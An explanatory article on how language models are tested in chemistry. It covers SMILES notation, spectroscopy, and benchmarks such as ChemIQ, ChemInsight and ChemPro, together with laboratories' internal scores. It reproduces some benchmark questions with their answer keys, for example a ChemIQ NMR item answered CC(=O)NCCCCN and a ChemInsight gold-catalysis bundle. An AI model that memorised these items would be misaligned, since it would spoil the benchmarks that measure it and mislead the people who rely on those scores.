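# Chemistry benchmarks that test language models on knowledge and multistep reasoning

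## Molecules, spectra and how language models are tested on them

A chemistry benchmark for language models is a fixed set of chemistry questions with known answers. Researchers give the questions to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text, and count the correct answers. Some questions only require the model to recall a single fact. Others provide measurements of an unknown compound and require the model to work out which atoms bond to which, a task chemists call structure determination or structure elucidation.

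Chemists do this work constantly, because reactions rarely give one clean product and they have to confirm what formed. Kamber (2026), in *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, a report from the AI company Anthropic on its own model Claude, says this check takes up most of the time chemists spend characterising their products.

### One molecule, written five ways

For most purposes here, a molecule is a mathematical graph in which the atoms are points and the bonds between them are lines. A bond can be single, double or triple. The graph leaves out distances, angles and the arrangement of the atoms in space (stereochemistry), and many of the tests ignore stereochemistry too. Carbon normally forms four bonds, nitrogen three, oxygen two and hydrogen one, so chemists can leave most hydrogens out of a drawing and still know where they belong. Atoms other than hydrogen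 are called heavy atoms, and their number is the usual measure of a molecule's size.

Ethyl acetate, a common solvent, has six heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms. Chemists draw five of them as a zigzag, in the order carbon, carbon, oxygen, carbon, carbon, with a second oxygen double-bonded to the fourth atom. The molecular formula, C4H8O2, gives the number of each kind of atom but not their arrangement. Methyl propanoate has the same formula, but the oxygen in its chain sits one place further along, after the carbon with the double bond instead of before it. Compounds that share a formula are called isomers, and choosing among them is most of the difficulty in determining a structure.

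A systematic name specifies how a molecule's atoms are arranged. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) maintains rules for naming a structure so that another chemist can redraw it from the name. Under these rules, ethyl acetate is called ethyl ethanoate. "Ethanoate" stands for the two-carbon part with the double-bonded oxygen, and "ethyl" for the two-carbon group attached to it. A molecule can have more than one valid name, and chemists use "ethyl acetate" far more often.

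Computers and most of the benchmarks use SMILES, the Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System, which David Weininger began in the 1980s. It writes the molecular graph as one line of text. The writer starts at one atom, follows the bonds and writes the symbol of each heavy atom along the way. Neighbouring symbols share a single bond unless there is a sign between them (= for a double bond, # for a triple one). Parentheses enclose a side branch. To write a ring, the writer breaks one of its bonds and marks the two loose ends with the same digit, so cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, becomes C1CCCCC1. Lower-case letters mark aromatic rings such as benzene, c1ccccc1.

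Ethyl acetate can be written in SMILES as CCOC(=O)C, starting from the ethyl end, or as O=C(C)OCC, starting from the double-bonded oxygen. A program can use a fixed procedure to pick one string for each molecule, called the canonical SMILES, although different programs may pick different ones. A randomised SMILES starts from another atom or takes the branches in another order. It describes the same molecule, but the change can lower a model's score.

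### What the formula and the spectra reveal

The formula alone already limits the possibilities. A carbon compound without rings or multiple bonds holds the greatest possible number of hydrogens, two for each carbon plus two more. Every ring costs two hydrogens, every double bond also costs two, and a triple bond costs four. The degree of unsaturation counts these losses in pairs:

(2C + 2 + N − H − X) / 2

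Here C, N and H are the numbers of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen atoms, and X is the number of halogens (fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine). Farmer, Kennepohl and colleagues, in *Calculating Degree of Unsaturation*, explain the terms. A halogen takes the place of one hydrogen, a nitrogen makes room for one more, and oxygen drops out because inserting it into a molecule leaves the hydrogen count unchanged. For ethyl acetate:

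(2 × 4 + 2 + 0 − 8 − 0) / 2 = 1

That one degree is the double bond to oxygen. The formula gives only the total number of degrees of unsaturation. Benzene, C6H6, has four, from one ring and three double bonds, but Farmer and colleagues point out that the same formula also fits open chains with double and triple bonds.

Infrared spectroscopy measures which frequencies of infrared light a sample absorbs. Bonds vibrate at characteristic frequencies, so the spectrum shows which functional groups (small recurring clusters of atoms, such as a carbon double-bonded to oxygen) the molecule contains. For example, ethyl acetate absorbs strongly somewhat above 1,700 cm⁻¹, the region typical of a carbon–oxygen double bond. This absorption is good evidence that the molecule contains the group, though only weak evidence of the group's position.

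A mass spectrometer measures the masses of a molecule and its fragments. In the type described in NC State's teaching material, a beam of electrons turns the molecules into charged ions, many of which break up, and a magnet sorts the ions by their ratio of mass to charge. Ethyl acetate gives a peak at 88 for the whole molecule, one at 73 for the ion that has lost a CH3 group (mass 15), and one at 43 for the ion that has lost its OCH2CH3 group (mass 45). High-resolution instruments measure mass precisely enough to narrow down the molecular formula. In tandem mass spectrometry (MS/MS), the instrument selects one ion and breaks it up, and the spectrum lists the masses and intensities of only that ion's fragments.

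Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives the most detail about how the atoms connect. LibreTexts' *Structure Determination I*, a chapter of a free online chemistry textbook, describes it as the nearest thing chemists have to a "molecular camera". The sample sits in a strong magnetic field and absorbs radio waves, and the exact frequency at which a nucleus absorbs depends on the electrons around it. The nucleus of ordinary hydrogen is a single proton, hence the name proton NMR, or ¹H NMR. Hydrogens in equivalent positions share one signal, and each signal has three features that a chemist reads:

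- The chemical shift is the signal's position on a scale in parts per million (ppm), written δ. A nearby oxygen draws electrons away from a hydrogen and moves its signal to a higher value.
- The integration is the area under the signal, which is proportional to the number of hydrogens behind it. It gives ratios only: areas of 3 to 2 could also mean six hydrogens and four.
- The splitting is the number of peaks into which the signal divides. In the simple case, n hydrogens on the neighbouring carbons produce n + 1 peaks: a singlet for no neighbours, a doublet for one, a triplet for two, a quartet for three.

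Carbon NMR (¹³C NMR) detects the isotope carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon. Chemists usually record it so that each distinct carbon appears as a single line. They rely on the number of lines and their shifts, because peak areas are a poor guide to the number of atoms. The proton values below are approximate and come from the University of Bristol's *Spectra of ethyl acetate*, and the carbon values are typical for the compound.

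| Part of ethyl acetate | Proton shift (ppm) | Integration | Splitting | Carbon shift (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH3 of the ethyl group | 1.3 | 3 | triplet | 14 |
| CH2 next to oxygen | 4.1 | 2 | quartet | 60 |
| C=O | no hydrogen | – | – | 171 |
| CH3 next to C=O | 1.9 | 3 | singlet | 21 |

An exercise in LibreTexts' *¹H NMR Signal Integration and Splitting* shows why a chemist needs all of these features together. The task is to identify a compound C4H8O2 whose proton spectrum has one singlet, one triplet and one quartet, and there are two accepted answers, ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate. Their integrations also match, so only the chemical shifts distinguish them. In ethyl acetate the quartet is near 4 ppm because the CH2 group is bonded to oxygen, while in methyl propanoate the singlet is in that region and the quartet is a little above 2 ppm.

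Two-dimensional (2D) NMR spreads the signals over two axes, and a peak at a pair of shifts means that the two nuclei are linked. The three experiments that come up most often detect different links. COSY pairs hydrogens that couple, usually across two or three bonds. HSQC pairs each hydrogen with the carbon that carries it, and HMBC pairs hydrogens with carbons roughly two to four bonds away. A fourth experiment, NOESY, pairs hydrogens that are close in space, whether or not bonds connect them. In ethyl acetate, COSY links the signals at 1.3 and 4.1 ppm, which identifies an ethyl group. HMBC then links both the CH2 at 4.1 and the lone CH3 at 1.9 to the same carbon at 171. This connects the two halves of the molecule across an oxygen that neither proton nor carbon NMR can detect directly.

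Researchers give a language model a spectrum as text by writing it as a peak list. The proton spectrum of ethyl acetate becomes δ 1.3 (3H, t), 1.9 (3H, s), 4.1 (2H, q), where t, s and q stand for triplet, singlet and quartet. Much of the work is already done by then, because someone has decided which bumps in the recorded curve are signals and which are noise, solvent or impurities. Some peak lists are simulated. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, generated theirs with prediction software, whereas Kamber used measured lists that a chemist had copied by hand from the supporting data of recent preprints.

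### Questions, answer keys and scores

ChemIQ, a benchmark built by Runcie and colleagues, contains 816 questions that a program generated from databases and templates. One question gives the formula C6H14N2O and lists of proton and carbon NMR peaks, and the answer must be a SMILES string without comments. The correct answer is CC(=O)NCCCCN. The proton list accounts for only 11 of the 14 hydrogens because it omits the three on nitrogen. A solver has to allow for such gaps, since hydrogens on nitrogen and oxygen move rapidly between molecules and often give blurred signals or none.

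The simplest baseline is chance. Guessing scores 25% on average on four-option multiple-choice questions. Runcie and colleagues estimate that it succeeds about 1 time in 6 on their ring-counting questions, 1 in 25 on carbon counting, and practically never when the model must write out a structure. An existing program can also serve as the baseline. For the smaller NMR problems in ChemIQ, Runcie and colleagues picked 46 molecules, 23 that an earlier neural network had ranked first among its candidates and 23 that it had not, so the network scores 50% on the set by construction.

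Scores on small question sets also have a wide margin of error. If a model solves a share p of n questions, the usual 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that answers 10 of 50 questions correctly scores 20%, give or take 11 percentage points, so another model with 13 correct answers has not clearly done better.

Tests where the answer is a molecule often use three scores. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is the same molecule as the reference, but the model may write that molecule as any valid string. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. It runs from 0 to 1, and two molecules that share 12 features out of 20 score 0.6. Top-k accuracy is the share of problems for which the right answer is among the model's first k candidates.

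Suppose a model receives the spectra of ethyl acetate and ranks methyl propanoate first and ethyl acetate second. It fails exact match on its first answer, gets partial credit on Tanimoto similarity, and passes on top-3 accuracy. Kamber asked Claude Opus 4.7 for up to three ranked SMILES strings per problem, which suits top-k scoring. Kamber ran each problem three times because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently on another run.

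For SMILES answers, Runcie and colleagues use software to convert the model's string and the reference to canonical form and compare the two. Names are harder to mark because a molecule can have several correct ones. Earlier benchmarks typically accepted only the single name listed in a database. ChemIQ instead passes the name the model gives to OPSIN, a program that turns names into structures, and accepts any name that yields the intended molecule.

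### Plain models, prompts and reasoning models

In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains the question and perhaps some format instructions, but no worked examples, and the model has had no prior training on the task. Each worked example counts as one "shot", and a prompt with several makes the test few-shot. Zero-shot results are closer to what a chemist would get by pasting a problem into a chat window. A model can lose marks by misunderstanding the required format as well as by getting the chemistry wrong, so the results mix two abilities.

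A plain model starts answering immediately. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on the ones before it. A model that replies with only a SMILES string therefore has no written intermediate results to build on. In zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the user changes only the request, asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering. How much this helps varies with the task.

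A reasoning model has had further training to write long intermediate reasoning without being asked. Its developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn a reward, typically for a correct final answer. On ChemIQ, OpenAI's non-reasoning model GPT-4o, in its November 2024 version, averaged 33 tokens per question. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, from January 2025, averaged about 1,600 at its lowest setting and about 19,000 at its highest.

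Because of these settings, a model's name does not fully identify what a benchmark measured. Runcie and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with seven different allowances, from 128 to 32,768 reasoning tokens, and users can turn off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Access to tools matters too. A model that can run chemistry software can use it to count the carbon atoms in a SMILES string, while the OpenAI models in the ChemIQ tests had no such software and had to count them from the text.

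## What chemistry benchmarks ask, from single facts to linked problems

Chemistry questions range from recalling a single fact to working out an unknown structure, with several other kinds in between. Benchmarks mix these kinds in different proportions, so the same model can score very differently on two benchmarks without the results conflicting.

### Five types of question

Most benchmark questions belong to one of five types. The table gives an invented example of each.

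| Type | Example | Answer | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | W | Retrieve one stored fact |
| Calculation | 12.0 g of acetic acid reacts with excess ethanol. How much ethyl acetate forms at a yield of 75%? | 13.2 g | Convert grams to moles and back, then apply the yield |
| Translation between notations | Write propan-2-ol in SMILES. | CC(C)O | Keep the structure and change the notation |
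| Prediction | Which boils at a higher temperature, butan-1-ol or diethyl ether? | Butan-1-ol | Apply a general rule (hydrogen bonds raise boiling points) to particular compounds |
| Construction | A compound C3H6O gives a single proton NMR signal and absorbs infrared light near 1,715 cm⁻¹. Write its SMILES. | CC(=O)C | Assemble a structure that fits all the evidence |

Solving the construction example takes several inferences, and later ones depend on earlier ones. The formula has one degree of unsaturation, so the molecule contains either a ring or a double bond. The infrared absorption points to a carbon–oxygen double bond. The single proton signal means that all six hydrogens occupy equivalent positions, so there must be a CH3 group on each side of the C=O, which makes the compound acetone.

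Errors build up along such a chain. A solver who gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The number of steps can vary even within one type of question, since a calculation can be a single division or a long series of conversions.

The solver's prior knowledge also matters. Anyone who knows the naming rules can translate propan-2-ol into SMILES. The name aspirin doesn't indicate the structure, so a solver has to recall the structure before writing the SMILES, and the task mixes recall with translation. ChemIQ contains both translation and construction questions, while MolPuzzle, a benchmark of spectral puzzles, consists mainly of construction questions.

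### Broad benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

ChemLLMBench is the oldest of the broad benchmarks. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) built it in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* by turning existing chemistry datasets into eight tasks with 100 test questions each. They ran five models five times on every task, with and without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 ranked first or tied for first on six of the eight tasks.

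One of the eight tasks was translating between names, formulas and SMILES, where the best accuracy was 8%. In four others, the model predicted a molecule's properties, whether a reaction gives a high yield, which product it gives, or which reagent from a list suits it best. Two tasks required construction: proposing starting materials for a given product (retrosynthesis) and designing a molecule from a written description. In the last task, captioning, the model described a given molecule in words.

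The GPT models did worst where they had to read and write SMILES precisely. Their accuracy was 70% below that of Chemformer, a specialised model, in predicting reaction products and 40% below it in retrosynthesis. They came much closer to specialised methods when the answer was a category. They even beat two standard machine-learning methods at predicting molecular properties, and did well at describing molecules in words.

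These results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because Guo and colleagues told the models to return only the answer, so the models could not reason in writing first.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ChemEval*, objected that public datasets cover too little of what research chemists do. With chemists' help they assembled 42 tasks in four levels:

- Five tasks test knowledge, with formats from true/false questions to calculations. These are in Chinese, the rest in English.
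- Fifteen concern scientific papers. In eleven of them the model extracts details such as the solvent, temperature or yield of a reaction.
- Nine concern molecules, including translation between notations and the prediction of properties.
- Thirteen come under "scientific knowledge deduction", such as recommending a catalyst, predicting a product or deriving an intermediate (a short-lived compound formed on the way to the product).

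The extraction tasks fall outside the five types because the text given to the model already contains the answer. Tasks at the top level may not require deduction, despite the level's name. For example, a model could recommend the usual solvent for a familiar reaction from memory.

Among the 12 models tested, general ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were good at literature tasks and following instructions, but weaker on tasks that required advanced chemical knowledge. Models with special training in chemistry showed the opposite pattern. An average over all 42 tasks would hide this difference and depend heavily on how many literature tasks the benchmark includes.

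GPQA, by David Rein and colleagues, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that PhD-level experts wrote and verified, according to *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026). A multiple-choice question can require a long chain of inferences, but the solver only has to pick the right option, not write out a chemical structure.

ChemBench, which Adrian Mirza and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, compares language models with human chemists. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) lists ChemBench as a mix of multiple-choice and open questions at undergraduate and graduate level. Hu and colleagues use the name more loosely, also applying it to the eight tasks of ChemLLMBench.

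ChemPro covers school chemistry, with about 4,100 multiple-choice and numerical questions. Baranwal and Vyas sorted the questions by source rather than asking experts to rate the difficulty of each one. The table includes the multiple-choice accuracy of o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI that was among the best they tested.

| Tier | Source | Questions | Accuracy of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Online quizzes on elementary concepts | 795 | 97% |
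| Medium | Indian school textbooks, grades 9–10 | 335 | 99% |
| Challenging | Indian school textbooks, grades 11–12 | 665 | 85% |
| Difficult | JEE Mains, an Indian university entrance exam, 2020–2024 | 2,315 | 76% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 13 points between the two upper tiers across 45 models. The exam follows the same official syllabus as the textbooks, so Baranwal and Vyas attribute the fall to the structure of the exam questions, which combine more steps, unit conversions and conditions. Two invented questions show the difference. "How many moles are there in 9.0 g of water?" takes one division (0.50). "What volume of hydrogen, at 25 °C and 1 bar, forms when 9.0 g of water reacts with excess sodium?" takes the same division, then the reaction equation and the gas law (about 6.2 litres).

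This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of steps. An entrance exam has to separate strong applicants from one another, so its setters also have reason to include tempting wrong options and less familiar facts. A question's source is an imperfect guide to difficulty at the lower end too, since all 18 models for which Baranwal and Vyas list scores by tier did better on the medium questions than on the easy ones.

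Tools did not help on the hardest tier, where ChemCrow, an agent that gives a language model access to chemistry software, scored 68% and GPT-4o scored 71%. As a human reference, Baranwal and Vyas cite the top 100 students, who typically score 97–100% on the chemistry sections of the original exams. Those students never took ChemPro, and they are not typical of exam takers. OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

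### ChemInsight and its bundles of linked questions

ChemInsight, which Hu and colleagues published in November 2026, tests linked reasoning more directly. Its main set has 203 questions, mostly on organic chemistry, grouped into 50 bundles and worth 262 points in total. In 23 of the bundles, called "essence bundles", the questions build on one another and become harder. All the questions are new, none is multiple choice, and the answers cannot be looked up in chemical databases.

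One published bundle starts from a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond next to a three-carbon ring. A gold catalyst activates the triple bond, which then takes up an oxygen atom from a sulfur compound. The first question is what product forms, with the answer written as a SMILES string. The second is what forms from a slightly different starting molecule, and the third is why this small change gives a completely different product. According to the answer key, a three-membered ring is so strained that it expands before a competing rearrangement can take place, whereas a four-membered ring is less strained, so the rearrangement happens first.

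The published version of this bundle mistakenly gives both starting molecules the same SMILES string, with a three-membered ring, although the second product and the explanation require a four-membered ring. If the models received this text, a model that reasoned correctly from it would have lost points.

Hu and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, eight of them in reasoning mode. They had each model answer every question eight times and averaged the scores. They call this "8-shot" sampling, meaning eight attempts rather than eight worked examples. Software marked SMILES answers by exact match. A language model marked written answers against a reference and a list of key phrases, and could give partial credit.

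The scope score is the share of all 262 points that a model earns. The depth score increases with progress within essence bundles. The other columns show three of the six abilities that Hu and colleagues use to classify the questions, and a question can count towards more than one.

| Model | Scope | Depth | Structure generation | Calculation and counting | Structure–property reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
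| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8% | 10.7% | 20.2% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 6.9% | 7.8% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 37.1% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 20.8% | 6.7% | 12.0% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1% | 4.7% | 9.1% | 35.9% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 15.1% | 3.4% | 6.3% | 11.7% | 32.5% |
| Ring-1T | 15.1% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 25.7% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 22.5% | 29.2% |
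| Ling-1T (no reasoning) | 12.2% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (no reasoning) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 23.8% | 30.0% |

Human experts reached a scope score of 36.3%, 8.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. These experts may be less qualified than the word suggests. Hu and colleagues use "expert" to mean chemistry majors at top universities when they set the difficulty of the questions, and they don't report how many people took the human test, how long they had or what aids they could use. The comparison shows that the questions are hard for trained people too, but it is a weak basis for estimating the precise gap between models and chemists.

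Hu and colleagues identify calculation and counting as the only area where the models were not clearly weak. The table supports this for Gemini 3 Pro, but seven of the ten models did better on structure–property reasoning than on calculation and counting. Calculation is worth only 17 points, so a few questions can change a model's score in that column considerably.

The depth score of a bundle follows this formula:

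D = 2S × sin³(πw / 2)

S is the number of points the model earned in the bundle, and w is the share of the bundle it completed. For a bundle worth four points:

| Share completed (w) | Points earned (S) | Depth score (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 3 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 4 | 8.0 |

Two half-finished bundles therefore score 2.8 depth points together, while one finished bundle and one total failure score 8. Both results add four points to scope. The formula rewards following a problem to the end, which fits the benchmark's aim, although the exact shape of the curve is a choice that doesn't follow from the data.

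The depth percentages are low partly because of how Hu and colleagues calculate them. They divide the total by 524, twice the points of the whole benchmark, but only the 23 essence bundles can earn depth points, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

Small differences in depth also warrant caution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same scope score, but Hu and colleagues consider GPT-5's lead in depth, 6.9% to 5.9%, meaningful. That lead is about five depth points, less than half the twelve a model earns by completing a single six-point bundle, such as the one on gold catalysis.

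### Does SMILES explain the low scores?

Hu and colleagues added a separate diagnosis set of 50 single-step questions to find out why models fail. Thirty test whether a model can identify a structure and write it in a standard notation, and the other twenty test whether it can link a structure to a property. A person with ordinary chemistry software or a database could answer nearly all of them.

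Reasoning models answered about 90% of the property questions correctly, and the two models without reasoning answered about 76%. The models were much less accurate at translating common names. Their accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% when translating a name such as quinine into an IUPAC name, and from 29.4% to 56.6% when translating into SMILES.

The same models scored much lower on the linked questions, with between 29% and 45% on structure–property reasoning in the main set. Some of this drop probably comes from having to combine several inferences, but the main set also contains harder chemistry, so the difference does not measure the effect of linking alone.

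Hu and colleagues conclude that reading and writing SMILES is the main bottleneck. Their main evidence is that differences in performance on SMILES questions account for about 82% of the variance in total score between models. For example, GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on structure–property reasoning and on selectivity (predicting which of several possible products forms), but finished 6.3 points behind overall because it scored 7.8% on structure generation, compared with 20.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

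However, a large part of a total will usually explain much of the variation in that total. Structure-generation questions, whose answers are typically SMILES strings, carry 172 of the 262 points. Suppose that these were all the SMILES questions, and that the models' percentage scores varied equally and independently on them and on the remaining 90 points. The SMILES questions would then account for this share of the variance:

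172² / (172² + 90²) ≈ 79%

This is close to the reported 82%, and the calculation assumes nothing special about SMILES. It is only a rough check because the real scores are not independent, but it shows that the weighting of the questions can produce a figure of this size. We can see from the 82% which questions separate the models, but not why the models get them wrong.

A model may give a wrong SMILES string because it worked out the right product but lost an atom or closed a ring in the wrong place while writing it. It may also have misunderstood the reaction and written a correct string for the wrong molecule. Exact-match scoring gives zero in both cases. Test designers could distinguish these errors by also asking for the product in words, or by describing the correct product to the model and asking only for its SMILES.

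The diagnosis set partly does this, since its questions involve no reaction. Its low scores are evidence that models have trouble with notation. But the questions start from common names, so a model can also fail because it does not remember the structure. It may know from its training text that quinine is bitter and treats malaria without knowing the molecule's full structure.

Notation is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The best score was 56.6% for writing SMILES in the diagnosis set and 20.2% for structure generation in the main set. The molecules differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that models often fail to work out the product.

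Some of the gap between text and SMILES answers may also come from differences in marking. A SMILES answer with one misplaced atom earns nothing, whereas a written answer can earn partial credit. In the gold-catalysis bundle, a written explanation earns full marks if it covers any one of five key phrases. However, the marking instructions for written answers also require a zero for any concept that appears in neither the question nor the reference, even if it is chemically true.

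### Laboratories' own chemistry tests

More recent results come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic runs an internal evaluation called "Organic chemistry, V2", which covers working out structures from spectra, planning multistep syntheses, predicting reaction products and interpreting images of chemical structures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, reports that the company had recently added harder problems on the advice of expert chemists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives a second set of scores, including some for models from Google and OpenAI.

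| Model | July 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 58.9% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 43.2% |

Scores for the three models in both reports rose by 3.1 to 5.4 points in under six weeks, although the models had not changed. Anthropic attributes the new figures to feedback from outside experts. Scores from different reports are therefore not directly comparable, even when the test has the same name. In the September column, the three strongest Claude models lead Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol by about 18 points or more. That gap is far larger than the revisions, but Anthropic designed and ran the test itself.

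These scores should not be compared with ChemInsight's to measure progress either. The questions are different, and models in Anthropic's test can run code and use installed software packages, while ChemInsight measures only their written responses to the prompt.

Anthropic does not publish the questions. This keeps them out of training data, but outsiders also can't check the answer key or see how much each kind of task contributes to the total score. A model could gain several points through better synthesis planning without getting better at interpreting spectra.

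Other laboratories run similar tests. OpenAI worked with industry experts on benchmarks in medicinal chemistry and other fields for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research. Anthropic has released newer models since the September report, including Claude Opus 5.5 later that month and the two described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. The 69.2% result dates from early September 2026, so it may already understate what the best models can do.

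## Reading a molecule from a line of text

Chemists usually see a molecule as a drawing, in which bonded atoms are next to each other. A language model usually receives it as a SMILES string and has to work out the bonds from the text. If it gets them wrong, its knowledge of chemistry is of little use.

### Why SMILES strings are hard to read

One of the ring-counting questions in ChemIQ contains this molecule:

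s1c2n(cc1)cc(n2)C(N1C(c2ccccn2)c2c(CC1)c1ccccc1[nH]2)=O

The oxygen at the end of the string has a double bond to the carbon just before "(N1", but 19 other heavy atoms are written between them because the parentheses enclose a long branch. To find that carbon, a reader has to go back to the matching opening parenthesis, skipping the smaller pairs inside.

Ring closures are another difficulty, because a digit can be reused once its ring has closed. In the string above, the digits 1 and 2 each appear six times, forming three pairs each, so the molecule has six rings. When Runcie and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini this question, it correctly answered six, although the summary of its reasoning at one point mentioned only two rings.

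The digits also cause mistakes in writing strings. Suppose the fluorine in c1cc(F)ccn1 is to be replaced with a pyrrolidine ring, written N1CCCC1. Pasting one string into the other gives c1cc(N1CCCC1)ccn1. The outer ring is still open when a program reaches the 1 after the N, so the program closes that ring there and joins the wrong atoms. The pyrrolidine needs a different digit, as in c1cc(N2CCCC2)ccn1. *From Answers to States* (2026) documents this mistake in a larger molecule, where Qwen3.5-Plus attached the pyrrolidine at the right place but reused the digit 1. Software could still read the string, but it found nine rings instead of the model's stated seven.

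Tokens do not correspond one-to-one with atoms. A run of several carbons may form a single token, while one atom in square brackets may take up several. The letter C can stand for carbon or begin Cl, the symbol for chlorine. Most hydrogens are left out, so the reader has to infer them.

### One shortest path in two strings

Take a ring of six carbons that carries a fluorine and an iodine. Both of these strings describe it:

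- FC1CC(I)CCC1
- C1C(F)CCCC1I

The task is to count the bonds on the shortest path from fluorine to iodine. In FC1CC(I)CCC1, that path follows the order of the text, from fluorine through the first three carbons to iodine, so it has four bonds. A reader who doesn't notice the ring still gets the right answer.

C1C(F)CCCC1I takes more work. Number the carbons from 1 to 6 in the order of the text.

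1. The fluorine is on carbon 2 and the iodine on carbon 6.
2. Each carbon bonds to the next one in the text, which gives the bonds 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6.
3. The digit 1 follows both carbon 1 and carbon 6, so these two also share a bond.
4. There are now two routes from carbon 2 to carbon 6. The route through carbons 3, 4 and 5 has four bonds, and the route through carbon 1 has two.
5. The bonds to fluorine and iodine add two more, for totals of six and four. The shortest path has four bonds.

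A reader who overlooks the digits answers six. Larger molecules have more routes to compare, especially if they contain fused rings (rings that share a bond).

### ChemIQ's results

ChemIQ has eight categories of short-answer questions, and the model must write each answer itself. Runcie and colleagues released it in May 2025 and published it in a journal that December. The table shows how three reasoning models from early to mid-2025, each at its highest reasoning setting, performed on six of the categories.

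| Task | Questions | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon counting | 50 | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| Ring counting | 48 | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Shortest path, canonical SMILES | 54 | 89% | 72% | 67% |
| Shortest path, randomised SMILES | 54 | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| Atom mapping, semi-canonical SMILES | 92 | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Atom mapping, randomised SMILES | 92 | 50% | 39% | 52% |
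| Naming, canonical SMILES | 100 | 29% | 44% | 30% |
| Naming, randomised SMILES | 100 | 28% | 33% | 10% |
| Reaction prediction, canonical SMILES | 45 | 56% | 62% | 53% |
| Reaction prediction, randomised SMILES | 45 | 64% | 49% | 38% |

The other two categories are structure determination from NMR data and a puzzle in which each halogen adds a hidden number to a molecule's score. The puzzle is mostly algebra, and o3-mini solved all 40 examples.

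The non-reasoning GPT-4o scored 4% on counting carbon atoms, about what guessing would achieve, even though the task looks trivial. Counting rings is easier, partly because a solver can count the ring-closure digits and halve the total without understanding the structure.

In atom mapping, the model receives two strings for the same molecule and has to match their atoms. Ethyl acetate, for example, can be written as CCOC(=O)C or O=C(C)OCC. If atoms are numbered from left to right, atoms 1 to 6 of the first string correspond to atoms 6, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 3 of the second. A single wrong pair makes the answer wrong, and even six atoms can be matched in 720 ways, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right. The largest molecule that o3-mini mapped correctly had 24 heavy atoms, but the model's accuracy was low for molecules with more than 20.

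To name a molecule, a model must read its structure and then apply the IUPAC rules. Runcie and colleagues found that o3-mini correctly named 39% of molecules without a fused ring system but only 9% of those with one. They also attached three halogens to simple ring skeletons, making 20 molecules from each. Given canonical SMILES, o3-mini named every molecule built on benzene or pyridine, which have one ring, but only eight of the 20 built on naphthalene and five of the 20 built on quinoline, which have two fused rings. Fused rings are harder to follow in SMILES and have more complicated numbering rules, so the errors could come from reading the structure, applying the rules, or both.

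The reaction questions cover nine types of reaction from undergraduate courses. Scores generally fell as the product's string required more changes. o3-mini was always right on SN2 reactions, which only replace a bromine with an oxygen. It was right on 18% of Suzuki–Miyaura couplings, which join two molecules through a new carbon–carbon bond. This coupling is among the best-known reactions in organic chemistry, so the low score probably comes more from errors in writing the product than from failure to recognise the reaction.

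### Canonical and randomised strings

Runcie and colleagues wrote each of the 54 molecules in their shortest-path questions in both canonical and randomised SMILES. At its highest setting, o3-mini solved 48 in canonical form and 30 in randomised form, a relative fall of 37%. The fall was 41% and 47% at its two lower settings, so they summarise it as about 40%. The other two models in the table had smaller falls, 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

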